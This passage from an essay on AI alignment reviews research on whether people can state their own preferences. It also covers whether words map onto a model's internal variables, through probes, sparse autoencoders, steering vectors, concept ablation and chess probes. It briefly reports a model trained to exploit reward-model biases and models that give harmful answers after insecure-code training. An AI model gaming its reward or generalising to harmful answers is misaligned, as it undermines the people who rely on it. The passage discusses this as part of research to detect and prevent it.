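| Homes, same choices for all | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
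| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The middle column matters because anyone who used a single attribute could score close to 1 just by naming it. About half the people choosing homes did this, as did 15 per cent of those choosing films. The last column checks that people weren't scoring well only by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

Another 421 observers each saw all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and earned a bonus for guessing that person's weights accurately. Their guesses had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the fitted weights for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. People therefore knew something about their own choices that observers could not work out from seeing those choices.

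This knowledge may come from sources other than introspection. A renter might remember earlier moves, or already know that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately. For someone designing a reward function, the accuracy of the reports matters more than the source of the knowledge, and the accuracy was higher than specialists expected. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

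People differed widely around these averages. Some reported their weights almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would do well. A system therefore can't find reliable informants by asking people how well they know themselves. It could check their reports against their choices, but the researchers needed about 100 choices per person to do that well.

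A high correlation also doesn't guarantee usable weights. Suppose a renter's choices fit weights of 0.5 for size, 0.1 for the kitchen and 0 for traffic, and she reports 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation is 1, because every report is 0.5 too high, but a system that used her figures would give a lot of weight to traffic, which she had ignored. It is therefore useful that Morris and colleagues also report the average size of the errors. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.13 and 0.12 in the two studies of homes and 0.21 for films. Errors of that size may do little harm when a system picks between two ordinary homes, but they matter more when a system maximises. In the earlier example of smiles and contentment, where the two weights added up to 1, any weight above 0.1 on the smile was enough to make the system produce smiles without contentment.

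### When parents choose a school

People did less well in another set of experiments, although the features were again named and displayed. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to imagine choosing a high school for their children. In the first study, 191 people each made 14 choices between three schools. They saw each school's scores on seven attributes, including graduation rate, average college entrance test result and share of students from ethnic minorities. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

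The correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.52. To find out how much of the shortfall from 1 came from the method, the researchers simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. The correlation for these simulated people was only 0.79, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.79 is better evidence of imperfect self-knowledge than the gap between 0.52 and 1. Across all four studies, the average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and parents of high-school children had as much difficulty reporting their weights as the general sample.

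These figures aren't directly comparable with those for homes and films. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person reported higher weights for the attributes she had weighted more, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who reported giving it more weight than others did had actually done so. Suppose three parents give the graduation rate weights of 30, 31 and 32 per cent, and report 32, 30 and 31. The correlation across the three parents is −0.5, even though each report is within two points of the actual weight.

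The practical difference was also smaller than the correlations suggest. Stated and fitted weights predicted different schools in only 16 to 21 per cent of decisions, so a system that chose schools from parents' stated weights would usually agree with one that had learned from their choices.

Parents may also know what influenced their choice but prefer not to say. One of the seven attributes was the share of minority students, and a parent who avoided schools with many minority students might not admit it to a researcher, or to herself. Morris and colleagues expect reports to be less accurate where social bias is involved, and homes and films gave people little to be embarrassed about.

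### Features that people have to think of

People given a table of attributes don't have to decide what belongs in it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can identify their own objectives for decisions that matter to them. Keeney is the decision analyst whose method of repeatedly asking "why" separates means from ends. The researchers asked students on business courses to list every objective relevant to their choice of course or summer internship. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a longer list and marked which of these they had already thought of.

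| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Already listed | Recognised only on the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business course, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business course, executives | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The researchers say that people left out nearly half of their objectives, but the reported averages come to slightly more than half. The students choosing internships were making a real decision at the time. They had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, and still missed as many objectives as the others.

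The missing objectives also mattered to people. In the internship study, people later rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 for importance, and those they had only recognised at 6.8. A week after making their lists, 35 per cent of the executives ranked first an objective they had not thought of themselves.

To check whether people would endorse any reasonable objective on a list, the researchers added one that nobody had mentioned to the internship ratings, the chance to mentor other employees. People gave it only 2.9 out of 9, so they were not rating everything highly. But the check can't show whether people recognised something they already cared about or, as Ghafouri and his co-authors might suspect, formed a new preference when they read it.

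The counts also mix means with ends. A student who lists "get a good job" may later tick "enhances my résumé", which she wants only because it leads to the job. She could match one objective on her own list to several on the longer one, which would reduce this problem but might not remove it. People may therefore forget fewer of the features they endorse than the table suggests.

Keeney found a similar pattern among 12 executives at Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen others. He interviewed each for about an hour, prompted them to think about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them their lists to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, though each named only 14 on average. As a group, they agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted.

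### Prompts that help

Asking people to check their lists of objectives does little good. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 business students first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. The researchers then gave each student one of six prompts at random.

| Second prompt | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
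| Warning that people usually list less than half of their important objectives | 2.77 |
| The warning, and a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
| The warning, and a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The warning, and a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
| The warning, and four categories to consider | 3.56 |

The warning accounted for most of the increase in objectives, and people added more when given higher targets. The categories produced no reliable gain over the warning alone. People rated the importance of the added objectives at 7.2 out of 9 and the original ones at 7.3, so they weren't just padding their lists to reach the target.

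In an experiment with 158 students, seeing examples seemed to make people's lists of objectives less complete. Students who saw four sample objectives before writing later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The samples, such as a school's reputation and ranking, may have kept students' attention on similar things. Students given categories at the start wrote longer lists, but they also missed an average of 7.9.

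Asking people about one named feature after another may keep them from thinking of others. If a help-desk system begins by asking callers about smiles and waiting times, for example, they may be less likely to think of contentment. Bond and colleagues recommend that people first make a list alone, then try to roughly double it, and consult a ready-made list last. Even after a prompt had helped people think of more objectives, they recognised many more when they saw a longer list. One way to build such a list is to combine many people's lists, as Keeney did at Seagate. This can recover objectives that individuals forgot, but it will miss any that they all take for granted.

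### Stated priorities and ratings of AI replies

People who rate an AI model's replies see only the text, not a table of attributes, and have to judge for themselves whether it is factual or helpful. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people said they wanted with how they rated replies in PRISM, one of the datasets in which Movva and colleagues looked for features. The comparison covered 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 people.

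Participants first scored the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity. Each then held a few conversations, usually about six. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. The researchers tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings, and found that the result depended on how they measured the attribute.

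The researchers took some measures from the text alone, counting numbers and capitalised words for factuality and cautious phrases for safety. On average, people's priorities had no detectable effect on how much they rewarded these measures. The researchers also measured each attribute by how other participants had judged the model that wrote the reply. Priorities did affect how much people rewarded these measures. For example, people who cared more about safety gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found safe. When the researchers tested both kinds of measure together, the average effect of a higher priority was 0.85 rating points for other people's judgements and 0.00 for the text measures. The effect disappeared when they matched each priority with the wrong attribute.

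The text measures were too poor to show whether people know what they want, though a researcher with only those measures might have concluded that they don't. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, was almost unrelated to how factual people found the replies they chose. The other participants' judgements have weaknesses too. They describe a model in general rather than the particular reply, and models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on all of them.

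Reply length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest link to ratings. Within a conversation, replies one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much they favoured length, but their comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so people were not just describing ratings they had already given.

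The researchers used simple rules to find these requests, and estimate that they caught only about a fifth of them. They also detected no link between a request and the ratings in the same conversation. Even so, the result suggests that a system would learn more about this feature by asking plainly about length than by asking about broad qualities.

After each conversation, people also said why they chose their preferred reply. Their reasons closely matched how they judged the reply on the same attribute, but were only weakly related to its length or other measured features. Someone who says she chose a reply because it was factual may be describing her impression accurately without knowing what created it. People tended to see longer replies as more factual. If length helped create that impression, a system trained on her ratings could learn to write longer replies even though she wanted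 factual ones.

Experience with language models did not seem to help. The researchers compared people by how familiar they were with the models and how often they used them, and found no significant difference in how well their priorities matched their ratings. Only about 10 per cent of participants said they were unfamiliar with them, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

There were too few ratings to show how well any particular person knew her own weights. Weights estimated from half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with those estimated from the other half. In simulations, so few conversations produced correlations close to zero even when people's weights differed in stable ways.

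This also limits what a system can gain from such data. A general model given no information about the individual picked the reply she preferred in 65.8 per cent of pairs. Adding her stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding her comments from other conversations raised it by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11 points.

### How much fits into words

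People may share some preferences that they cannot fully describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's shared preferences can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them, from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. They used these to create 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which papers would win prizes and which jokes would get the most votes.

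For each task, they built one predictor from criteria expressed in words, such as whether every step in a proof is justified. A language model scored each text on these criteria, and computer programs ran further checks, such as whether code runs. They trained a second predictor directly on the texts and judgements, so it could also learn patterns nobody had described. They call its advantage over the first predictor the articulability gap.

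They measured how often each predictor ranked a text people had favoured above one they had not. Guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories from a Reddit forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The criteria's gain over guessing was therefore about 57 per cent of the trained model's (0.165 against 0.292).

In most other fields, more of the predictable preference could be put into words. Spangher and colleagues report a share of at least 85 per cent for coding, mathematics, journalism and law, although the part that could not be put into words reached 26 per cent for some tasks in mathematics and 28 per cent for some in coding. That part was largest in creative writing and academic peer review, at 34 to 39 per cent.

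The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where words capture 61 to 85 per cent of what can be predicted. Elsewhere the paper calls humour highly articulable, because criteria such as misdirection captured about 85 per cent of what could be predicted about votes on Reddit jokes. The two descriptions are compatible if humour is near the top of the range and the other two fields are near the bottom. For humour, computer programs captured only about a third as much as the criteria in words did.

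A trained model can also gain an advantage by learning something irrelevant, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. To guard against this, the researchers searched for features that predicted the judgements without reflecting the quality of the text. They removed some from the texts, compared only texts that were alike on others, and adjusted the scores for the rest. To test the search, they added a footnote mark to 55 per cent of the favoured jokes and 15 per cent of the others, and the search found the mark. On the short stories, such controls lowered the trained model's score from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73, narrowing the gap without closing it.

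Adding more criteria did not close the gap with the trained model either. Going from 8 criteria to 144 improved the score on the stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that adding still more would not raise it much above 0.668. Better instructions and more capable judges helped little. These controls make it unlikely that a careless list explains the whole gap, but they can't prove that the trained model's remaining advantage comes from something people care about.

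The experiment also doesn't show what people themselves can say, because algorithms and language models found the criteria. One of the four methods, for example, named the components of a sparse autoencoder. A novelist might describe a good story better or much worse than these methods did.

Two people examined texts that the trained model rated highly and the criteria did not. They could often name what they noticed, such as clear writing, an unexpected twist or a new idea, but had trouble explaining exactly what made a text new or surprising. A person can therefore truthfully say she wants novelty and still leave a system unable to recognise it. The trained model may have had an advantage here because it had seen many other texts from the same field.

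The gap was smallest when experts picked a few winners and largest when crowds voted. In peer review, the criteria captured 64 per cent of what could be predicted about prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. This may be because experts choose for reasons they have had to defend to one another. But popularity is also a weaker sign of endorsement, since people may cite a paper because everyone else does. So a vote that can't be explained in words doesn't always reflect a value people can't express.

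### Does naming a feature make the difference?

These results would fit together if people could report weights well for features someone names and displays, and badly for features they have to think of themselves or don't notice. The renters had every attribute in front of them and reported their weights well. The business students had to produce their own lists and missed half of what they cared about. The survey of AI users didn't ask about length, and people's answers revealed little about how much they favoured long replies, except when they brought up length themselves.

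But forgetting a feature is different from misjudging how much it matters. A student who forgot about location might know exactly how much it mattered to her once she saw it on the list. Bond and colleagues did not compare people's importance ratings with their choices, so their studies can't show whether people accurately judge the importance of features they had forgotten.

The school choices are a more serious problem for this explanation. People had the names and scores of all seven attributes and still fell well short of the simulated informants. Films also gave worse results than homes, although people saw the same kind of table. Morris and colleagues invented the homes, so they could vary the attributes freely, but the films were real. Films with a good plot may often have good dialogue too, which would make it harder for both the researchers and the people choosing to separate the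 weight of plot from the weight of dialogue.

The studies also collected different amounts of data. Morris and colleagues had 100 choices from each person, Cash and Oppenheimer had 14, and Chen and colleagues had about six conversations. Fitted weights are less reliable with fewer choices, so an accurate report can look wrong. Self-knowledge may therefore decline less from homes to schools to AI replies than these results suggest.

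To settle the question, researchers could have the same people make 100 choices from tables and another 100 from ordinary adverts with photographs. They could also vary something people may not notice, such as the brightness of the photographs. If naming and displaying features helps people report their weights, their reports should be less accurate for the adverts, and least accurate for brightness. Morris and colleagues suggest testing more realistic choices and subtle visual cues, but none of these studies did so, so they provide little evidence about the kind of hidden influence Nisbett and Wilson had in mind.

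For now, naming features and showing them side by side looks useful but not sufficient. A help-desk system could give a caller summaries of two calls, each listing the waiting time, the outcome and the agent's manner, and ask what made one better. Her answer is likely to be more informative than a general statement of her priorities, but she may not mention flattery if it isn't in the summaries.

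### What moved people and what they endorse

The studies that compare people's reports with their choices or ratings measure whether people know what influenced those choices or ratings, not whether they endorse those influences. Suppose a renter's choices fit a weight of 0.3 on décor. If she reports 0.1 because she thinks décor should count for less than it did, Morris and colleagues would record an error of 0.2, even though a system choosing homes on her behalf should use 0.1.

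Someone can accurately report what influences her choices without endorsing it, and an inaccurate report doesn't show that she misunderstands herself. A parent may say that graduation rates matter most but then choose a school by parents' ratings. She may have misjudged her reasons, or she may have said what she thinks ought to matter. In the second case, a designer could learn from the mismatch that the ratings influence her more than she thinks they should. Similarly, someone who asks for concise answers but rates long ones highly may wish that length affected her less.

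The studies of forgotten objectives come closer to measuring endorsement, because participants judged what mattered to them without having to explain a choice. But the researchers did not ask whether participants wanted each thing for its own sake. Morris and colleagues did ask people which way of choosing they thought they should use, but did not analyse the answers in their paper.

A direct test would ask people how much each feature affected their choices and how much it should have. Researchers could then show them how much each feature had in fact affected their choices, as suggested earlier for voters, and see whether they change either answer. A caller who learns that flattery raised the ratings she gave an agent might say that it shouldn't count, or decide that she values a friendly agent after all.

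## Whether words pick out the right internal variable

Suppose a caller says that contentment should count and smiling should not, and she is right about herself. The help-desk system still can't act on the word "contentment" until someone connects the word to an internal representation, which is a pattern of activity inside the system that stands for some property of its input. The connection also has to hold in unfamiliar calls, because people asked her about contentment so that the system could handle calls where one occurs without the other.

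A word can fail to pick out the right variable because the system has none that matches it. A system that predicts clicks well enough from a caller's tone and the length of the call may never have needed one. Several variables may also match, such as one for relief after a refund and another for pleasure at a friendly voice. A score tied to relief would then miss callers who were content for the other reason. Or the chosen variable may fit the word in the calls someone looked at but track something else in other calls. The pointers problem, described earlier, explains why a system's concepts may not match people's. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a proposed match is real.

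### How researchers attach words to activity

A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that changes with every word the model reads. To build a probe for a word people care about, such as "content", people label calls "content" or "not content", and a program finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicts the labels. The weights define a direction in the model's activity. The program finds a best-fitting direction even if the model has no variable for contentment, and if every content caller in the examples also smiled, the direction may represent smiling instead.

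Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to compare replies, start from the activity instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the usual reason for using them: a model seems to represent more features than it has numbers to hold them, so the features overlap and each number takes part in many. The autoencoder tries to undo the overlap by writing the activity as a sum:

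activity ≈ s1 × d1 + s2 × d2 + s3 × d3 + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each s measures how strongly that component is present. Most of the strengths are zero at any one time. A language model usually labels the components, as it did for Movva and colleagues, and it can label them wrongly. The autoencoder can also make mistakes. It computes the strengths with a single simple formula, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this formula can miss a better breakdown of the same activity.

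Decoders turn a model's internal activity directly into sentences. Some also take a question, such as whether the caller is content, and answer it from the activity. A natural language autoencoder uses two adapted copies of the model. One turns the activity into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description. This needs no human labels, but a good rebuild shows only that the second copy can recover the activity from the description, not that the description is accurate. The two copies could use "the caller is at ease" as a code for a polite goodbye without making the rebuild any worse.

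Repeated descriptions of the same activity can also disagree. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model read several of them and list every distinct claim about the writer of the original text. The model is told to keep conflicting claims separate so that a later scoring step can account for the conflict.

### One label, two tests

Suppose a researcher finds a component that is most active in 20 calls where the caller sounds pleased, and a language model labels it "the caller is content". To test whether the label predicts the component's activity, she takes 1,000 other calls and uses follow-up interviews to establish which callers were content. If the label is right, the component should be active for content callers and inactive for the rest.

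| Calls | Number | Component active |
|---|---|---|
| Content, polite goodbye | 160 | 160 |
| Content, blunt goodbye | 40 | 0 |
| Not content, polite goodbye | 80 | 80 |
| Not content, blunt goodbye | 720 | 0 |

The component is active for 160 of the 200 content callers, a hit rate of 80 per cent, and for 80 of the 800 others, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Despite these respectable rates, it is wrong about contentment in all 120 calls where contentment and politeness differ. The description "The caller says goodbye politely" would fit all 1,000 calls. The researcher finds this out only because she recorded how callers said goodbye. Even with that record, she would have missed it if every content caller had been polite and every other caller blunt.

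She can also test the label by changing the component and watching what the system does. She raises the component's strength in 100 calls from unhappy callers. If it represents contentment, the system should now rate a complaint as less likely. This happens in 12 calls, but raising a randomly chosen component by the same amount has that effect in 10, so almost none of the 12 count as hits for the label. In 70 calls, the change also alters the system's prediction of how formally the caller writes letters, compared with 9 for the random component. Contentment shouldn't affect that prediction, so these are false alarms.

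A label can pass one test and fail the other. A system may represent contentment accurately but not use it, so the component predicts well but changing it does nothing. A strong intervention can also push activity to levels that never occur in real calls, and the system may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the label. Designers who want to use a component as a score depend mainly on the prediction test. They also need the component to predict well in the calls a maximiser would seek out, which a sample of ordinary calls may not include.

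### Labels that miss their components

Spangher and colleagues ran a prediction test of this kind while trying to name what their trained model had learned beyond the criteria they could put into words. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity as it processed 7,008 short stories. The autoencoder produced 194 components that tracked the unexplained part of the model's judgements. The researchers labelled the twelve strongest components based on the stories that activated them most, using phrases such as "domestic subversion via intimate voice". A language model then scored every story on each label.

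If a label were accurate, stories that scored high on it would also activate the component strongly. The rank correlation between the two (1 if they rank the stories identically, 0 if they are unrelated) was between 0.00 and 0.11 for eleven of the twelve labels and 0.24 for the other. The written criteria alone predicted with an accuracy of 0.667, where guessing scores 0.5, and adding all twelve labels raised this by only 0.007.

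A label this poor could still pass a check that required only statistical significance. With 7,008 stories, even a correlation of 0.03 is unlikely to be due to chance, so a label that scored 0.11 would pass, although it accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in how the component ranks the stories. Researchers therefore need to report how well a label fits, as well as whether it fits better than chance.

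The test covered twelve components from one task. Spangher and colleagues conclude that their naming method failed. They don't claim the components are impossible to describe, and a better labeller might have succeeded.

The same researchers had more success with descriptions of the texts themselves. They turned 89 descriptions, such as "posed as a question", into automatic measurements and checked each by hand on eight texts it flagged and six it did not. Overall, the property was present in 73 per cent of the flagged texts and absent from 93 per cent of the others. Only 47 of the 89 measurements passed, which required the property to be present in at least six of the eight flagged texts and no more than one of the six unflagged texts.

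A good description can stop working when the cases change. "Corrects a misconception in the question" passed on one set of answers from a mathematics website, which readers had voted on. It failed on another set from the same site, where it flagged plain answers that corrected nothing. Only 14 texts were checked each time, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The description "cheap or overused" failed for a different reason. The language model applied it to 99 per cent of jokes, probably because it read each joke with no others to compare it with. A help-desk system asked to reward "unusually patient" agents would have the same difficulty if it saw one call at a time.

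### One word, several directions

Researchers often intervene with a steering vector. They average a model's activity on examples that show some behaviour, subtract the average on examples that don't, and add the difference to the model's activity as it runs. If the behaviour corresponds to one direction in the model's activity, adding the vector should strengthen the behaviour in every context.

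Earlier experiments found that steering vectors often work on average but do nothing, or the opposite of what was intended, on some inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause by testing Llama 2-7B-Chat, now an old model, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector cleanly separated examples that showed the behaviour from those that didn't. Braun's explanation is that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

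Averaging can hide this. Suppose half of the contented callers are relieved and half are pleased, and the system represents these states by two directions at right angles. The average has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to each, where 1 means the same direction. With ten equally common kinds of contentment, all at right angles to one another, the similarity falls to about 0.32. Adding the average vector then pushes the system a little towards all ten kinds at once, a combination that perhaps no real caller showed.

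Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. A designer who tested only one would have no reason to suspect that others existed, and her choice could matter in situations where the vectors' effects differ.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding and steering concepts in *AxBench*, a benchmark that uses two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered the models better than any method that changed their internal activity. For detecting a concept in text, simple methods that learned from labelled examples did best, including the difference between two averages. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The benchmark took its concepts from existing labels of sparse-autoencoder components, so many of those components were poor detectors of the concepts in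 their own labels.

These results favour starting from examples of the concept people want over searching for a component with a suitable name. The examples still have to include cases where people smile without being content, or are content without smiling.

### When people's own list lacks a concept

Conversely, a system can rely on something that people have no word for or haven't thought to name. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs of this in the relations between concepts. One of their tasks is to detect sarcasm in news headlines. People might name positive and negative sentiment as relevant, and expect a headline with more of one to have less of the other. But the intensity of a headline's sentiment, which they might not name, rises with both. Positive and negative sentiment therefore seem to go together when judged by their links to intensity,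 although people treat them as opposites.

The researchers call a group of three concepts frustrated when the signs of their relations conflict in this way:

sign(A with B) ≠ sign(A with C) × sign(B with C)

Here A and B are concepts that people have named, and C is a direction that a sparse autoencoder found. For sarcasm, the left side is negative and the right side is positive. The method gives a difference between directions more weight if it changes a separate classifier's prediction on cases where that classifier is uncertain.

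In 600 simulated datasets, a model that could use only the named concepts was less accurate when a missing concept conflicted with them than when it reinforced them. A model without that restriction did about equally well in both cases. The researchers then tested 28,000 real headlines and, in a separate task, photographs of gulls and terns. In each task they found more conflict when they withheld one concept than when they included it, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from ten overlapping splits of the data. A plain comparison of directions, without the extra weighting, found no difference.

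The researchers knew which concept was missing because they had removed it themselves. Someone using the method on a new task would get an unnamed direction and have to label it. The method would also miss the help desk's main problem. If people have named smiles and clicks but not contentment, all three relations are positive, so the signs agree and nothing looks wrong. Features that rise and fall together are the hardest to tell apart in examples, and this test gives no information about them.

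### Representations a model can put into words

Some internal representations are closely tied to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for them with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how a small change in internal activity would affect the chance of the model producing that token now or later. It averages these estimates over a thousand prompts to capture what the activity generally disposes the model to say, then lists the highest-scoring tokens.

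Those words often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias". When the researchers suppressed these representations, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related representations largely reversed the gain.

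This is better evidence than a label written after the fact, because the lens matches each direction to a word by the direction's effect on the model's output, and the interventions show that the model also uses such directions in its reasoning. So for some concepts, a word does pick out an internal variable that affects behaviour. But most of the model's representations are not among these directions, and the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in one token.

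The lens also measures a model's disposition to say a word, which may differ from a judgement that the word applies. If a furious caller says "No, I'm perfectly happy", "happy" might be near the top of the list because the caller said it, or because the model is about to say that the caller isn't happy. A designer who wanted to reward contentment would still have to run the prediction test on calls like this one.

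### Removing a concept during training

Developers have already used people's judgements about internal concepts to change what a model learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, find directions in a model's activity and have people inspect the texts associated with them. People pick out the directions that stand for unwanted concepts. The method then deletes those directions from the activity throughout further training, so the model has to learn the task without them:

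new activity = activity − (activity · d) × d

Here d is the unwanted direction, with length 1, and the dot product measures how much of the activity lies along it. If the activity is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), removing that part leaves (0, 4).

One test used a known problem in which models trained to write insecure code also begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the chosen directions during training cut the harmful answers about tenfold, without changing or adding training examples and without making the model worse at the task it was learning. For the help desk, this would mean people could rule out smiles even when every recorded call with a smile also had a contented caller.

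The method needs people to recognise an unwanted concept, which is easier than defining the wanted one, but mistakes can still do harm. If a direction labelled "flattery" also carries information about contentment, deleting it makes contentment harder to learn. If flattery has several directions and people delete only one, training can use the others. In the experiment, people's choices were good enough in the cases tested, where the researchers already knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

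### New words and repaired ones

English may lack a word for a variable that matters. Hewitt and colleagues (2025) proposed coining one, and tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and used examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent that word. People can then use the word in requests. Coined words gave control over flattery, incorrect answers and the length of replies, among other things.

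The researchers also asked models to explain what the new words meant. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the coined word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. An explanation can pass this test and still mislead people, because some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that have a similar effect on the model but look unrelated to a human reader. A coined word can also inherit any ambiguity in the examples used to teach it.

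People and systems can also use the same existing word differently. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, give the example of a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The system chooses bright colours and cartoons, while the person wanted bold shapes and less text. Their framework lists seven places where two readings of a request can differ:

- which attributes matter
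- what values they should have
- how they depend on one another
- which combinations are allowed
- what to aim for
- how important each part is
- what the whole thing should resemble, such as a museum display or a birthday invitation

The system would first say how it interprets the request, so that the person can correct any part that is wrong. At the help desk, a supervisor who asked for "warmer" calls might learn that the system takes this to mean compliments and long greetings. She could answer that she meant patience and that compliments don't count. Without that step, she would have to work out the misunderstanding from the next batch of calls.

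The framework doesn't assume that the stated reading reveals the system's internal state. After the conversation, the system might describe "warm" exactly as the supervisor does and still favour calls with compliments. The dialogue corrects the description, but checking whether the behaviour has changed too would require testing the system on patient calls without compliments and impatient calls with them.

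### Using a model of what people believe

Instead of finding the variable for contentment directly, a system could try to work out its weight from people's ratings. Ratings mislead when people are wrong about what happened, so Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling their beliefs as well. They treat both the outcome and the person's belief about it as a set of features:

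true value = Σ weight × actual strength of the feature

rating = Σ weight × strength the person believes it has

The supervisor in the earlier example estimated 75 content callers under a plan that left 80 content, and 90 under a plan that left 50 content but hid the complaints. If she gives one point for each caller she believes is content, she rates the plans 75 and 90. Given her estimates as well as her ratings, a system can infer the weight of one point per content caller, apply it to the actual numbers, and value the plans at 80 and 50.

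The correction works only if her beliefs vary enough to reveal the weights. If she believes that smiles and contentment always occur together, her ratings fix only the sum of the two weights, as the labelled examples did, even if the system knows exactly what she believed.

It also requires the system to be able to rebuild the supervisor's features from its own by a fixed weighted sum, though it doesn't need one component for each of her features. For example, if the system represents relief and pleasure separately, adding the two could give her concept of contentment. The same sum must also turn the system's representation of what she believes into her actual beliefs about contentment. The system therefore has to represent "the supervisor thinks this caller is content" separately from "this caller is content", using matching features for both.

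As a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest adapting a large pretrained model to imitate the raters' beliefs and using its internal representations as the features. Nobody would have to name the right component, which would avoid the labelling mistakes that Spangher and colleagues ran into. But the method still depends on weighted sums of internal activity capturing what people mean, and Braun's results on unreliable steering vectors are a reason to doubt that they will do so for every concept.

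## Whether experience of human concepts improves the match

Training on human writing rewards a language model for learning people's concepts, as described earlier. If training on more human language, images and judgements brings a system's concepts closer to people's, the system might confuse smiles with contentment less often.

Two concepts match to the extent that they sort cases the same way. Researchers usually measure this on ordinary cases. But when a concept is used to specify a goal, the match must also hold in cases where an endorsed feature is present without an incidental one, or the reverse, as when a caller smiles while miserable.

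### Chess concepts learned without people

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, it should still have learned some of the same concepts as human players.

To find out, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes like those described earlier. They calculated the value of more than a hundred concepts for each position in a set taken from human games. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others, such as how freely the pieces can move, needed a formula. They then trained a probe to predict each concept from AlphaZero's internal activity. The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least partly. Many did badly until about step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, then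 improved rapidly.

Further training sometimes made the match worse. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, has a formula for how many threats a player faces or poses. AlphaZero's activity matched this formula more closely at first, then less closely as AlphaZero grew stronger.

One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, and the researchers examined the 0.05 per cent of 30,000 test positions where its error was largest. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. A likely reason is that Stockfish's formula still counts the queen, while AlphaZero's activity already reflects the queen's loss. A measure of average fit could easily hide such a rare disagreement, even though it concerns the most valuable piece in the game.

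In chess, such a mismatch may be an improvement. AlphaZero is trained to win, which is also the goal of human players, so if it abandons a human rule of thumb and wins more often, the rule was wrong. There is no comparable final result to settle a disagreement about contentment. A system that replaced people's concept of contentment with one that better predicted happy clicks would score higher as a result.

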